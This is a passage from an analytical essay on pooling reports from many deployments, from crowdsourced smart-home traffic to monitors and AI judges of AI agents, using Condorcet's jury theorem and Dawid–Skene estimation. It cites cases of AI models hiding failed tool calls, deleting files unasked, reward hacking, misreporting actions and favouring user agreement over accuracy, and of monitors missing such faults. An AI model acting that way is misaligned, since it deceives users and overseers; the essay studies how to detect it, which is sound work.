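A pool can also collect data and leave the counting to whoever uses it. Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues (2019) released *IoT Inspector*, a program that people run on a computer at home. It finds the devices on the home network, and the user chooses which ones to monitor. The program then intercepts traffic between those devices and the router and sends the researchers a summary that leaves out the traffic's contents. By the time the team wrote its paper, 4,322 users had contributed traffic from 44,956 devices.

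Researchers can also count reports from many deployments to answer their own questions, without an allow list, a threshold or blocking. Huang and colleagues found that 404 of 984 smart TVs had contacted known advertising or tracking services. Their data came from real homes, whereas *SERENIoT* used simulated ones. The count is probably too low, because half of the active users in the project's first 26 days collected less than about 35 minutes of traffic, and a TV that didn't contact a tracker in that time may have done so later.

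A bigger obstacle to building a baseline from these data is that users have to identify their own devices. Users labelled only 12,690 of the 44,956 devices, and their labels were inconsistent. The most common labels for 432 Google Home speakers were "voice assistant" (24.8%), "smart speaker" (18.3%) and "home assistant" (9.5%). All three are correct, but none came near a majority because the question had more than one correct answer. The team sorted the labels into standard categories by hand.

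The team then checked a sample of 522 labelled devices against other evidence, such as the names that devices announce on the home network. More than half of the devices made no such announcements, but for those that did, the announcements confirmed 98.7% of the labels. Information about which servers a device contacted was available for almost all devices and confirmed the maker for 72.2% of the sample. When the evidence conflicted with the label, the team often could not tell which was wrong.

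*What's on My Network?* (Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the data, covering more than 6,000 homes and 60,000 devices. Experts identified the makers of 245 devices, and the team compared their answers with each source of information. Of the 51 devices with a user label, only 17 had a label that gave the right maker. The team then used large language models to infer makers from all the sources combined, and trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model was 98.69% accurate across 2,015 makers, but this figure mainly measures agreement with the larger models, because only their labels cover so many makers.

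The labels that Huang and colleagues offer other researchers give a device's category and maker, such as "camera" and "Wyze", but not its firmware version. Even if the maker is correct, someone who wants a baseline for what most cameras running one version do would have to work out the version first.

### Counterparts for AI models

Existing projects for AI models have some parts of such a pool. Several respond to the common complaint that a model gets worse in the weeks after its release. One user's impression is weak evidence of whether it does.

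*Introducing* (Benenson, 2026) presents Code Canary, a public survey for users of coding agents, which are AI models that write and edit software. Anthropic already asks users of its coding agent to rate it, but Benenson points out that the answers go to the company and users never see the totals. Code Canary is meant to collect such answers in the open. Each user reports on their own deployment, so of these projects it comes closest to a pool like *SERENIoT*'s. However, a user who gives a poor rating doesn't report what the model did, and may not know whether the model was at fault. Benenson notes that the cause may be the task or the user's own hastily written code.

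Another approach is to have one careful observer ask the same questions every day. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, a project that tests Anthropic's model Opus 5.5. The project screened 2,336 questions and kept 78, most of which the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because such questions are the most sensitive to a small change. The model answered 58.4% correctly in the first ten days, then 59.2% and 57.1% in the next two ten-day periods. Neither difference was statistically significant.

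The test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 percentage points or more between such periods. As a trial, the project replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5, and the accuracy scores did not reliably reveal the switch. Answer length was more informative. When the project set the model to low reasoning effort, its output shrank by 62%, while accuracy fell by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.5.

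If 25 users ran the same 78 questions every day and their random errors were independent, pooling their results would reduce the smallest detectable change by a factor of five, to about 1.3 points. By comparing results, they could also discover whether the company serves different users differently. But pooling would not correct flaws in the questions. The project reviewed 80 questions, two of which it later excluded, and found eight answer keys that seemed wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Nearly all of these flaws would affect every user's results.

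*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) also runs daily tests, with 11 suites of everyday tasks and models from several companies. It records accuracy, cost and response time and publishes the results on a dashboard. Here too a single team makes the observations, so the results describe many models, but each used in only one place.

Large numbers of people do vote on AI models in arenas. In the one that Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes, a user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user picks the better one. The arena then calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that users prefer model A to model B depends on the difference between their scores:

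P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If the two models have equal scores, the probability that A wins is one half, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Hiding the models' names keeps users from voting for a favourite company. But the votes only record which of two results users preferred, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still conceal failed calls to other programs if users liked the finished websites and never saw the failures.

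Datasets of conversations that users have agreed to share resemble IoT Inspector's data. Users supply the conversations, and a researcher can check each one for something specific, such as whether the model mentioned an error. If the dataset omits the exact model version or the hidden instructions that an organisation gave the model, a researcher can't tell whether two conversations belong in the same count.

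Schemes for reporting flaws have the reverse problem. A person reporting a flaw can describe the version, setting and failure in detail, and one good report can prove that the failure is possible. But hardly anyone reports that a model worked. If 300 people report that a model hid a failed call, there could have been 400 failed calls or four million, so the scheme can't show what the model usually does.

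### Who chooses to report

When people report mainly because something went wrong, even a complete count of accurate reports can mislead. Let q be the share of deployments that show a behaviour, and suppose their users are r times as likely to report as the others. The behaviour's share of the reports is then

rq / (rq + 1 − q).

If an AI model hides failed calls in 5% of organisations, and those organisations are 20 times as likely to send a report, 51% of the reports will describe hidden failures. Under a majority vote, hiding failures would then count as normal. Collecting more reports in the same way would only increase confidence in this result.

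Automatic reporting removes much of this bias, because a router sends its records whether or not the owner has noticed a problem. But owners still choose whether to join. People who install a program to inspect their home network are probably more worried about privacy than their neighbours, and they may have changed their devices' settings accordingly.

In *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild*, Mazhar and Shafiq (2020) studied traffic from 220 homes in one American metropolitan area, using data from a company that makes home router software. The participants were customers who had agreed to take part in research, including early adopters and friends and family of the company's employees. Such people may own newer devices or install updates sooner.

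Their data also show that many devices can come from few households. The 16 smart cameras in the study were in only five homes, and the 29 smart speakers in only nine. If each camera counts as one vote, a household with many cameras can outweigh several others, although all its cameras share one network and one owner. Counting each home once per device version would prevent this but make the pool smaller.

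### Fake and coordinated reports

Some reporters may want the pool to reach a wrong answer. Their votes are neither independent nor better than chance, because they all deliberately give the same false report. The number of such reporters an attacker needs depends on the threshold and on how the honest observers vote.

Suppose n honest observers report, a share h of them say yes, and an entry is listed only if more than a share t of all reports are yeses. To get the entry onto the list, an attacker must add more than n(t − h)/(1 − t) false yeses. To keep it off, the attacker must add at least n(h − t)/t false noes. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 honest observers.

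| Threshold | Fake reports needed to add a server that no honest observer has seen | Fake reports needed to remove a server that 90% of them have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 334 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 1,001 | 800 |
| 75% | 3,001 | 200 |

A higher threshold makes it harder to add a malicious server to the list but easier to remove a legitimate one. If routers block everything outside the list, removing a camera's storage server stops the camera from saving video in every home. Close votes take even fewer fake reports to manipulate. If 45% of 1,000 honest observers have already seen a server, 101 fake reports are enough to push it over a threshold of 50%.

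Attackers can get these votes by taking over real devices or by faking new ones. Thomasset and Barrera argue that the first is hard for popular devices because there are so many of them, but acknowledge that rare devices have less protection. In their system, faking routers takes computing power, since each router has to compete to solve puzzles. But home routers are slow, and the researchers concede that an attacker with powerful computers could easily outcompete many of them. As one alternative, they suggest tying each vote to an identity built into an Intel chip, which would make the system depend on a single manufacturer.

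Mirsky and colleagues assume that most devices are healthy at the start, because they come straight from the manufacturer. They distinguish open pools, which anyone can join, from closed pools, which admit only invited devices. For an open pool, they recommend that a central organisation register new members, so an attacker can't create many accounts and take over the vote. Relying on a central organisation gives up part of the independence that a blockchain is supposed to provide.

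In a survey about an AI model, someone may be able to invent a respondent with only an email address. Requiring proof that each account has used the model would make this harder, but the company that runs the model is usually best placed to provide that proof, and it has an interest in the result.

Checking for duplicates can also conflict with privacy. IoT Inspector protects volunteers by creating a random identifier each time someone installs it and by not collecting the user's public internet address. Huang and colleagues assume that each identifier is one user, so a person who installed the program on ten computers would count as ten people.

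## Testing whether observers are right more often than wrong

Even if every report in a pool is honest and counts once, a majority helps only if the observers are right more than half the time on the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general competence, the probability of being right across a range of questions, from specific competence, the probability of being right in one type of case. General competence is the average of specific competences, weighted by how often each type of case comes up. A judge who is right about most trials may still be wrong about most trials in which an honest-seeming witness lies.

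Suppose a router is right 99% of the time about each of 36 servers that its camera contacts daily, but only 10% of the time about each of four servers that the camera contacts in unusual circumstances. Its average accuracy over the 40 servers is about 90%. A majority vote among a large pool of independent routers like this would almost certainly be right about the 36 common servers and wrong about the four rare ones.

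### Behaviour that most observers never see

Suppose an AI model deletes a file without being asked in one session out of 1,000, and each observer watches 100 sessions. The chance of watching 100 sessions without seeing this happen is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. If the observers vote on whether the model ever does this, and those who haven't seen it vote no, each observer has only about a 9.5% chance of being right.

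A majority of three such observers is right about 2.5% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.02% of the time. Among 101 observers, about ten will have seen a deletion, but a correct majority needs 51. Adding observers makes the majority less likely to be right, as the theorem predicts for any competence below one half.

Watching for longer helps. After m sessions, an observer has seen the behaviour with probability 1 − 0.999^m, which first exceeds one half at m = 693. An observer needs 916 sessions to reach a competence of 0.6, at which a majority of 101 observers is right 98% of the time. Together, those 101 observers would need more than 92,000 sessions.

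If the observers pool their sessions instead of their verdicts, about 3,900 sessions give the same 98% chance of at least one sighting. One hundred observers with 100 sessions each have 10,000 sessions. The chance that at least one of those sessions contains a deletion is about 99.995%, even though the majority verdict of the same observers is almost certain to be wrong.

The vote loses so much because it treats a yes and a no as equally informative. An observer who has watched 100 sessions without a deletion has learned little, since that was 90% likely even if the model deletes files in 0.1% of sessions. A recording of one deletion settles the question. Pooling the sessions also gives an estimate of the rate. Ten sightings in 10,000 sessions suggest about 0.1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, and if there were none, the rate would probably be below 0.03%.

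This calculation assumes that every session has the same chance of showing the behaviour. If the model deletes files in every session at one organisation in 1,000 and never elsewhere, the average rate is the same, but observers at 100 randomly chosen organisations have only a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, however long they watch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for at least one occurrence when query i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ:

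1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ).

Researchers found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A pool therefore needs varied deployments as well as many sessions.

Real misbehaviour can be rarer than one in 1,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. One type, which they call calculator hacking, is a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a model credit in training without doing what its developers wanted). It occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.4, so an observer would need to check about 1,970 responses to be more likely than not to see one case. The team works at OpenAI and used automated graders to analyse about 1.3 million conversations, a number that few outside observers could see on their own.

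### How many sightings are enough

Observers sometimes report things that didn't happen, so listing anything a single observer has reported, as the rare-behaviour example suggests, can include false reports. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, point out that Condorcet's theorem describes competence with one number, although observers can err in two ways, by missing a real behaviour or by reporting one that doesn't exist. In a large group of independent observers, the share of yes reports is close to the true-positive rate if the behaviour is real and close to the false-positive rate if it isn't. A threshold works if it lies between these two rates. A threshold of one half therefore works only if most observers detect a real behaviour and most correctly reject a false one.

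Suppose 9.5% of observers report a behaviour if it is real, and 1% report it by mistake if it isn't. For a pool of 100 independent observers, the choice looks like this:

| Reports needed | Chance of listing a real behaviour | Chance of listing one that never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 48% | almost 0 |
| 51 (a majority) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

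Five reports would be a good threshold here, although 95% of the pool may have seen nothing.

An observer's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If one in five suspected behaviours is real, each of these observers is right about 81% of the time, mainly because it correctly says no to the four that aren't. The majority vote of a large group of these observers is no in every case, so it is right 80% of the time, slightly less often than one observer. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 81% average would wrongly predict that the majority is almost always right.

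A low threshold also admits behaviour that is real but rare, whether or not it is legitimate. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector, whose program does some things only during a fire. If 50 of 10,000 detectors sense smoke while the pool is recording, only 0.5% of the reports will include this behaviour. The team's merging rule, with a default threshold of 25%, would discard it, and a monitor would later raise a false alarm about a detector that was working correctly. But an attack on 50 detectors, or a fault that affects one unit in 200, would produce the same count, so no threshold on the number of reports can separate the three cases.

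It makes sense to use different thresholds for different purposes. One checked recording is enough to establish that a behaviour happens. Allowing the behaviour automatically in every home should require more, either a high count of reports or other evidence that it is harmless. For the smoke detector, someone can press the test button or hold a smoke source under the sensor, then compare the result with the 50 reports.

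### Twenty-four products in the laboratory and in people's homes

He and colleagues compared what can be learned about a product from one laboratory unit and from a crowd. In the laboratory, they tested 144 functions across 24 home products, such as showing live video or changing a thermostat's temperature. Six of the products lost functions when limited to the domains they had contacted before. The researchers ran the test both from their American laboratory and with the devices registered as German and connected through a server in Germany.

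For the crowd, they used the volunteers' data from IoT Inspector, which included 3,461 devices of these 24 products. They built lists from that data and tested them on their own devices, two to four years after the volunteers had recorded it. Each list identified servers either by full hostname, such as avs-alexa-6-na.amazon.com, or only by domain, such as amazon.com.

| Source of the list | Where the team tested it | Products that kept all functions, by domain | Products that kept all functions, by hostname |
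|---|---|---|---|
| The same device, at least a week earlier | US laboratory | 18 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| The same device, at least a week earlier | Through Germany | 13 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Volunteers' devices, years earlier | US laboratory | 17 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

At the domain level, old data from strangers' devices worked almost as well as a recent recording of the same device, and 128 of the 144 functions kept working in both cases. The crowd's data worked much less well at the hostname level, though some of the failures were due to the data's age.

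Hostnames also varied widely between homes at the time of the recordings. On average, a sample had to include 54.9% of a product's devices to cover 95% of the hostnames that any of them contacted, so testing one or two units in a laboratory misses most of this variation. Many makers spread their traffic over large sets of interchangeable servers, so of two identical cameras, one may contact oculus1802 and the other oculus2975 at the same company. For each such server, most observers would truthfully report that their camera never contacts it, and a majority vote would exclude them all. Most observers get the answer right if the question is about the domain instead of the individual server.

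The broader question has a drawback, because a domain can include servers unrelated to the maker. For example, amazonaws.com was on the lists of 13 products, but anyone can rent a server there, including an attacker.

He and colleagues also varied the number of devices that must have contacted a server before it went on the list. With a threshold of one, lists of hostnames covered at least 95% of a typical new device's traffic for 20 products. With a threshold of five, they did so for only 12. For Google Home speakers, however, a threshold of 26 worked about as well as a threshold of one, presumably because nearly all their traffic goes to a few servers that every unit contacts. The sample size needed also varied, from five devices for Ecobee thermostats to 200 for Sonos speakers. Using a single threshold or sample size for all products would therefore be a poor choice.

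The Lutron Bridge and the Amazon Fire Stick failed to complete a factory reset with the crowd's lists of domains, probably because few volunteers had reset their devices while recording. Crowd and laboratory data are worth combining, because researchers can trigger a reset in a laboratory at any time but can't easily reproduce a thousand homes there.

### Planted cases with known answers

A tester can measure an observer's competence most directly by giving it cases with known answers. In a home, the tester can switch on a light and check whether the observer reports it. For the AI model that sometimes hides failed calls, the tester can make a call fail on purpose and ask the observer whether the model's answer included the failure.

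Hu, Dubois and Choffnes (2023), in *BehavIoT*, built a set of cases with known answers for home devices. They repeated most interactions, such as turning on a bulb, at least 30 times and used screenshots to confirm that each one had worked. However, about 98.5% of the traffic in their laboratory came from background activity, for which they had no known answers. An observer could therefore recognise every test interaction and still be poor at judging most of what a device sends.

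Thirty cases are also too few to show that an observer is slightly better than chance. If it gets 18 of 30 right, its estimated competence is 60% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so its true competence could easily be below 50%. It takes about 100 cases to tell 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and about 10,000 to tell 51% from 50%. The tester needs that many cases for each type of question.

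The planted cases must include normal behaviour, because an observer that flags everything detects every fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested AI judges on 400 records of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which contained one planted fault. One judge flagged 99% of the faulty records, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty record with the clean record it came from and subtracts the flag rate for clean records from the rate for faulty ones. By this measure, the judge had no ability to detect faults.

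A better judge in the same test was much more competent on some questions than on others. It flagged all 200 faults of four types, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and none of the clean records. But it flagged only 9 of the 50 cases where the agent's reply contained an invented promise to the customer.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested voting by such judges. Six judges from three families of openly available models reviewed 416 records of AI agents working with simulated hospital files. Each record contained one planted fault. The judges saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it had received. The table gives the share of faults the judges detected, overall and for some of the eight fault types.

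| Planted fault | Average single judge | Majority of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% |
| Agent reports an order it never placed | 80% | 90% |
| Agent ignores a laboratory result | 78% | 85% |
| Agent misreports a value | 49% | 35% |
| All eight types | 84% | 87% |

Voting helped or made no difference where single judges were usually right, and did harm where they were wrong about half the time. Part of the harm comes from having an even number of judges. If a majority of six means at least four, independent judges who each detect a fault 49% of the time would reach a majority for it only about a third of the time. Judges also sometimes noticed a fault without reporting it. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

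Faults are far more common in a test that plants them than in ordinary use. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of real records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

Users' ratings may be an even worse guide to some faults. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of one AI model given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user. But about 400 people who discussed opinions or edited emails with these versions rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying. This is a reason not to count a user's satisfaction as a vote that the model behaved correctly, although the tasks didn't test whether people could spot a false answer.

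### Estimating competence from disagreement

Planting cases takes work, and for some questions nobody knows the answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate observers' error rates without known answers. Their application was medical records, but people now use the method on crowd workers and AI judges. For yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

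1. Make a first guess at each answer, for example from the share of observers who said yes.
2. Treat these guesses as provisionally true, and estimate how often each observer says yes when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that more reliable observers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A simple case shows why disagreement contains this information. Suppose three observers are each equally good at recognising a yes and a no, and their errors are independent. Let pᵢ be the competence of observer i and dᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect observer. If a₁₂ is the share of questions on which observers 1 and 2 agree, then

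2a₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂,

and the same holds for the other pairs. Solving the three equations gives

d₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If observers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, then d₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. So d₁ is 0.8 and observer 1 is right 90% of the time. Observers 2 and 3 are right 80% and 60% of the time, respectively.

But d₁ could also be −0.8. Observers who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time agree with one another as often as observers who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The full method has the same ambiguity, because swapping yes and no throughout fits the reports equally well. In practice, analysts assume that the observers are mostly right, and disagreement can then show which observers are better than others. But it can't show that they are right more often than wrong, as Condorcet's theorem requires, so some planted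 cases are still necessary.

The method also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, the chance that one observer errs does not depend on whether another does. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, states this assumption explicitly. Suppose observers 1 and 2 run the same program, which is right 60% of the time, and observer 3 is independent and right 80% of the time. The two copies always agree, even when they are wrong, and each agrees with observer 3 on 56% of questions. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and observer 3 is 56% accurate.

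*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested AI judges on whether one sentence follows from another. The Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of questions, and a plain majority vote was right on 72.0%. On another of the paper's four datasets, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority.

The method also works less well on small datasets, because it has to estimate a separate error table for every observer. On a five-point rating scale, each table has 25 cells (Ahn, 2026, *AGORA*). In Ahn's test on translations, the method agreed with human ratings slightly better than a simple average of the judges did when it had 19,725 items, and slightly worse when it had 50.

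In a camera pool, the observers would also need to answer the same questions. Routers in different homes never see the same connection, so the method can compare them only on questions about the whole version, such as whether it contacts server X. Since each router gets one error table for all such questions, a router that is excellent on common servers would get a good rating even if it were unreliable on rare ones. The operator could fit separate tables for common and rare behaviour, but each table would then be estimated from fewer questions.

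### Observers of unequal competence

Some observers can be no better than a coin flip. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises results showing that, for independent voters and under mild conditions, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty if average competence stays above one half. Differences in competence can even help slightly. In the earlier example of one observer at 90% and two at 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three observers who are each at the average of 70%.

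Adding weaker observers can lower a pool's reliability even when they are better than chance. If three independent observers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two more who are each right 55% of the time lowers that figure to 84.7%.

As before, an added pair can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as possible. In a group whose members all have competence p, the correct side is then more often one vote ahead than one short, by a factor of p/(1 − p). So two newcomers with competence r improve the majority only if

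(r/(1 − r))² > p/(1 − p).

The value of r must exceed two-thirds when p = 0.8, but only about 0.55 when p = 0.6. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the group, so even a small pool of good observers should be selective.

Real groups can gain from pooling their judgements despite such differences. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* reports that groups of radiologists found more true cases and raised fewer false alarms than their best member, whichever of three rules they used to combine their judgements. The gains levelled off at about nine members.

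A pool can also keep its weak observers and give their votes less weight. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that a weighted majority with sufficiently accurate weights is the best rule if observers are conditionally independent. For observers who are equally good at recognising a yes and a no, the right weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An observer at 80% gets a weight of 1.39 and one at 55% gets 0.20. The two newcomers can no longer overturn the majority among the three better observers, so the pool is still right 89.6% of the time.

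*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that weak observers may still be useful as tie-breakers. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and a coin settles their disagreements, the pair is right 80% of the time overall. If an observer who is right 55% of the time settles them instead, the figure rises to 81.6%. An observer who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so the pool counts its yes as a no. Reversing its answers is safe only if planted cases have shown that it is wrong that often on this kind of question.

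## Finding out what the deployments share

Routers that pass every planted test can still all be wrong together. In the forgotten test setting example, even accurate routers vote wrongly on the maker's intention, because the common cause of their errors is in the cameras. A pool operator has to know what the deployments share and which of those things could mislead every observer at once.

### Jurors who all have the same evidence

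Jurors in a trial all see the same witnesses and exhibits. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of a wind that blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If the hair looks like convincing evidence of guilt, a larger jury is no more likely to reach the right verdict, because the added jurors see the same hair.

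Their model, published in 2004, adds one step to Condorcet's. The true state of the world, x (guilty or innocent), produces a body of evidence, e, and the jurors base their votes on e alone. They can still disagree, because one juror may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, another as a sign of guilt, and a third may miss it. But everything that any juror knows about the case is part of e.

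For each body of evidence there is an ideal vote, f(e). It is the vote that a perfect interpreter would cast after seeing e, without knowing x. Evidence is misleading if the ideal vote is wrong. The model makes three assumptions:

- **Common signal:** once the evidence is fixed, the true state makes no further difference to how the jurors are likely to vote.
- **Competence:** for every possible body of evidence e, each juror casts the ideal vote with the same probability pₑ, which is greater than 1/2. It might be 0.95 if the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 if it is sparse.
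- **Independence:** once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent.

Competence here means skill at reading the evidence, which is different from being right about the defendant. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches

P(f(E) = x | X = x),

which is the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof starts by fixing one body of evidence. The votes are then independent, and each matches the ideal vote with probability pₑ. By the law of large numbers, the share of ideal votes approaches pₑ, so the probability that the majority casts the ideal vote approaches 1. This is true for every body of evidence, so it is also true on average over all possible evidence. A very large jury therefore almost certainly reaches the ideal verdict, and that verdict is correct whenever the evidence is not misleading.

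If jurors are equally good at reading all evidence, and the evidence is misleading with probability m, a jury of n is correct with probability

(1 − m) · P(n) + m · (1 − P(n)),

where P(n) is the value from Condorcet's formula. For jurors who cast the ideal vote 60% of the time:

| Number of jurors | Evidence never misleading | Evidence misleading 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
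| 25 | 85% | 81% |
| 101 | 98% | 93% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% |

Most mistakes by small juries come from jurors who misread the evidence, but almost all the mistakes that remain in large juries come from evidence that is itself misleading.

A large majority doesn't show that the evidence is sound, because the share of votes on the winning side approaches pₑ whether or not the evidence is misleading. If 95 of 100 jurors vote to convict, the evidence was probably easy to read, but misleading evidence, such as a stray hair, can also be very easy to read.

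Dietrich and List accept that Condorcet's theorem could apply if every juror had a separate item of evidence. In the published version of their paper, they put this requirement in causal terms, saying that the state of the world must be the "latest common cause" of the votes. This suggests that an operator could check a pool by tracing the chain of causes from the fact in question to the reports and looking for anything along the way that affects more than one report.

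If the question is what this version of the camera does, the firmware is part of the fact being judged. The chain then divides into separate cameras and routers, so the requirement can be met if the routers have no shared faults. If the question is what the maker intended, the chain begins with a design decision and passes through the firmware before it divides. The firmware then has the same role as the evidence in court, and the reports from all the homes are readings of it.

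### Shared quirks and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how likely it would be otherwise.

Take the earlier case in which all cameras of one version contact server X, and one in ten such version-wide behaviours is a shared quirk, meaning that nobody intended it. Let a be the probability that n routers all report the contact. Because every camera has the same firmware, a is the same whether the contact is intended or a quirk. The probability of a quirk after n agreeing reports is

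(0.1 × a) / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × a) = 0.1.

The number of homes cancels out, so the probability of a quirk is 10% whether 10 reports agree or 10,000 do. This is also true if the routers are imperfect. For example, if each router detects a real contact 95% of the time, a is 0.95ⁿ under both hypotheses and still cancels.

The first few reports rule out local causes. Suppose one household notices the contact and assigns a 45% probability to a deliberate feature, 5% to a shared quirk, and 50% to something local, such as an intruder or a setting the owner changed. Suppose also that a local cause would produce the same contact in any other home only 1% of the time.

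| Homes that show the contact | Deliberate feature | Shared quirk | Local cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% | practically 0 |

Nearly all of the change in the probabilities comes from the second home. Its agreement with the first also doubles the probability of a shared quirk, from 5% to 10%, because agreement supports both version-wide explanations. The ratio between them stays at nine to one throughout.

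This argument's weak point is its assumption that quirks are as widespread as deliberate features. If quirks typically appeared in only 80% of cameras, while deliberate features appeared in all of them, agreement among ten homes would reduce the probability of a quirk from 10% to about 1%. Some faults do appear in only some homes. The Xiaomi camera fault, for example, could affect only users with very poor connections. But owners can also switch deliberate features off, and in that case perfect agreement would be slight evidence of a quirk. For a connection that the firmware makes every night regardless of settings, it seems natural to assume that a quirk would be as widespread as a deliberate feature.

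The 10% probability of a quirk has to come from outside the pool, such as from an audit of similar products. Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change it. Suppose a design document would list server X 80% of the time if the contact were deliberate and 5% of the time if it were a quirk. Finding the server listed would lower the probability of a quirk to 0.7%, and finding it omitted would raise it to about 35%.

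### When copies are good samples

The same copies are good evidence for a claim about typical behaviour. When we measure how often a version of an AI model mentions failed calls to other programs, each failed call is a new trial of the same weights. The trials can come out differently because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. If the true rate is 92%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen failed calls, and about 0.3 points with 10,000.

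An insurer can learn from a hospital's records of 1,000 calls here only because their models share the same weights. Sharing becomes a problem when the deployments also have something in common that the claim leaves out. If all 1,000 calls came from organisations that had copied the same instruction, "always explain technical problems to the user", the 92% would reflect the weights and that instruction together. An organisation that didn't use the instruction might see a much lower rate.

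### Competence or independence, but not both

A pool operator might try to defend Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, separately. The operator might check routers against hundreds of version-wide behaviours whose purpose the makers have disclosed, and find that a router's report is right about the maker's intention 86% of the time, which seems to establish competence. The operator could then argue that the errors are independent because, once the firmware is fixed, any that remain come from separate accidents in separate homes.

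*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) shows that this argument is flawed because its two halves use different probabilities. One is the probability for a problem drawn at random from a large class, and the other is for a particular problem with all its circumstances fixed.

If routers detect a contact 95% of the time and one in ten version-wide behaviours is a quirk, the 86% is a weighted average of 95% on deliberate behaviour and 5% on quirks.

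If the operator holds the problem fixed, the routers' errors are independent, but their competence on server X is either 95% or 5%. The operator can't tell which without knowing what the maker intended, which is what the vote was meant to establish. Dietrich makes the same point about near-unanimous votes in general. Such a vote suggests that competence on the problem is close to 1 or close to 0, but doesn't show which.

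If the operator leaves the problem random, the routers do have a competence of 86%, but they are not independent. Once we learn that one router was wrong about a behaviour, the probability that a second router is wrong about it rises from 14% to 66%, because the first error suggests that the behaviour is a quirk. Dietrich gives the example of a vote in which 99 of the first 100 voters turn out to be wrong. The circumstances were then probably misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too.

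The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two conditions are in tension but don't contradict each other. Both could hold if circumstances were never misleading, but real problems are rarely like that.

Dietrich thinks average competence is usually safe to assume, partly because people who notice that they are more often wrong than right can reverse their judgements. This reason is weaker for routers, because a household rarely finds out what the maker intended, so nobody would notice that the votes needed reversing.

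Fixing the circumstances can also remove most of the randomness that a jury theorem needs. Dietrich notes that if voters are perfectly rational and share all the relevant evidence, each vote is fully determined. Monitoring programs come closer to this than people do. If a thousand copies of one deterministic program are given the same record, they all produce the same report, so the majority is exactly as reliable as one copy.

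### A theorem for easy and difficult questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) respond to this tension by assuming that votes are independent once the circumstances are fixed, and by relaxing the competence assumption. In their running example, a government asks economic advisers whether a recession is coming. The advisers use the same published figures and theories, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

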